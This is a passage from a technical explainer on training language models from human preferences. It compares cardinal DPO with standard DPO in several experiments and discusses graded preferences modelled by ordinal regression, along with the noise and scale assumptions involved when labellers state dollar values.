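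Cardinal DPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO got 44 right and DPO 16, since both counted as correct when the labeller was indifferent. Stated amounts therefore contain information about overall preferences that a count of wins does not. The result may somewhat overstate cardinal DPO's advantage, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

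In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the true rewards. Cardinal DPO, which learned from the exact reward gaps, reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, which learned only from the order of the responses. The simulated choices contained no noise, so, unlike human choices, they gave DPO no information about the size of any gap.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral on the human data.

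| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

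Cardinal DPO did better on important pairs and worse on style, as we would expect if more of its training went to improvements that people value highly. But both methods ranked responses barely better than guessing, and Whitfill and Slocum report no standard errors for this table. With a larger β, both were right only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the measurements are unreliable. The simpler experiment with three prompts is stronger evidence.

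### Graded preferences

Some datasets ask annotators to grade how much better a response is, such as slightly or significantly better. Meta's Llama 2 team used these grades to require a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the strongest preference to the weakest. Other developers multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, or treated the grades as choice shares such as 95% and 85%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers choose these numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign grades.

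They instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. An annotator perceives the reward gap s plus some noise and reports a grade according to which thresholds the result falls between. The probability of a grade with lower threshold a and upper threshold b is

F(b − s) − F(a − s).

F can be logistic or normal, and the thresholds are estimated together with the rewards. Suppose "slightly better" covers perceived gaps from 0 to 1, "better" from 1 to 3, and "significantly better" above 3. For a true gap of 1.5, the logistic model predicts "slightly better" in 20% of judgments, "better" in 44%, "significantly better" in 18%, and a preference for the other response in 18%.

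Grades help most when the reward gap is large, because simple choices then carry the least information. People prefer the better response 99% of the time if the gap is 4.6 and 99.9% of the time if it is 6.9, so telling these gaps apart from choices alone takes many comparisons. But if annotators use "significantly better" when they perceive a gap of at least 5, they will choose that grade 40% of the time for the first gap and 87% for the second.

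On held-out data, the fitted models predicted about 85% of grades to within one level. This supports using grades as a source of information, but predictions can be this close even when the spacing between levels is wrong. The distances between thresholds are in units of the noise, so they depend on F, as ordinary reward gaps do. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if a model places every example between the right thresholds, the fit can keep improving as the rewards and thresholds grow without limit. They therefore add a penalty on large values, as others do when an option wins every comparison.

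Whitfill and Slocum reject such grades as a cardinal measure because a response rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. Ordinal regression does not assume that it is, but it does assume that annotators use the same thresholds for every prompt. If they call the corrected spelling "significantly better" because the difference is obvious, the grades will overstate the improvement, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

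### Noise and response scales in stated amounts

Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that earlier researchers avoided cardinal feedback because they expected it to be noisy, inconsistent between people and hard to give. Their own labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a small shared set. If that figure measures agreement on which response is better, guessing would give 50%.

Noise alone does not rule out asking labellers for dollar values. Suppose the spelling correction is worth $1 and labellers state $0.50 or $1.50 equally often, while the medical correction is worth $100 and they state $50 or $150 equally often. The average is correct in both cases, even though the noise is 100 times as large in the second. Averaging requires neither a link function nor equal noise across prompts. If labellers only chose between responses, they would choose the corrected one every time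 in both cases, and we could not infer the relative value of the two corrections from their choices.

The average stated values are correct only if labellers' errors cancel in dollars. If labellers are equally likely to double or halve the spelling correction's true value of $1, they state $1.25 on average. If the medical correction is harder to judge and they are equally likely to multiply or divide its true value of $100 by ten, they state $505 on average. The ratio between the corrections' values then appears to be 404 instead of 100. As with the value of travel time, a few very high valuations can dominate the average.

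People may also distort the amounts they state in a consistent way. A labeller who dislikes writing large sums might state $1 and $10 for improvements worth $1 and $100. The experiment with three prompts would rarely detect this, because $10 still outweighs two improvements at $1 each. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the rough size of the stated amounts than for their exact ratios. People may also exaggerate because they don't have to pay, but this is less serious if everyone exaggerates by the same factor, since the factor cancels.

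Combining amounts from different labellers requires a further assumption. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, so that a generous labeller doesn't count for more than a frugal one. If one labeller received mostly medical questions and another mostly casual conversation, this division would make serious and trivial improvements look equally valuable. Assigning pairs at random would prevent that, but the division would still remove any real difference in how much the labellers care.

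Asking people to state amounts therefore replaces the assumption about noise with assumptions about how people use numbers. These assumptions seem easier to defend in the spelling example, where the Bradley-Terry model must assign both corrections the same value. They are also easier to test, because researchers can ask for the same amount again or check the amounts against choices between whole models.

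Researchers could also use such choices to measure the ratio without asking people to state amounts. They could ask people whether they would rather have a model that corrects the medical advice or one that corrects 10, 100 or 1,000 spelling errors, and find the number at which their answers switch. This method assumes only that each spelling correction adds the same value and that people can judge such large bundles sensibly.
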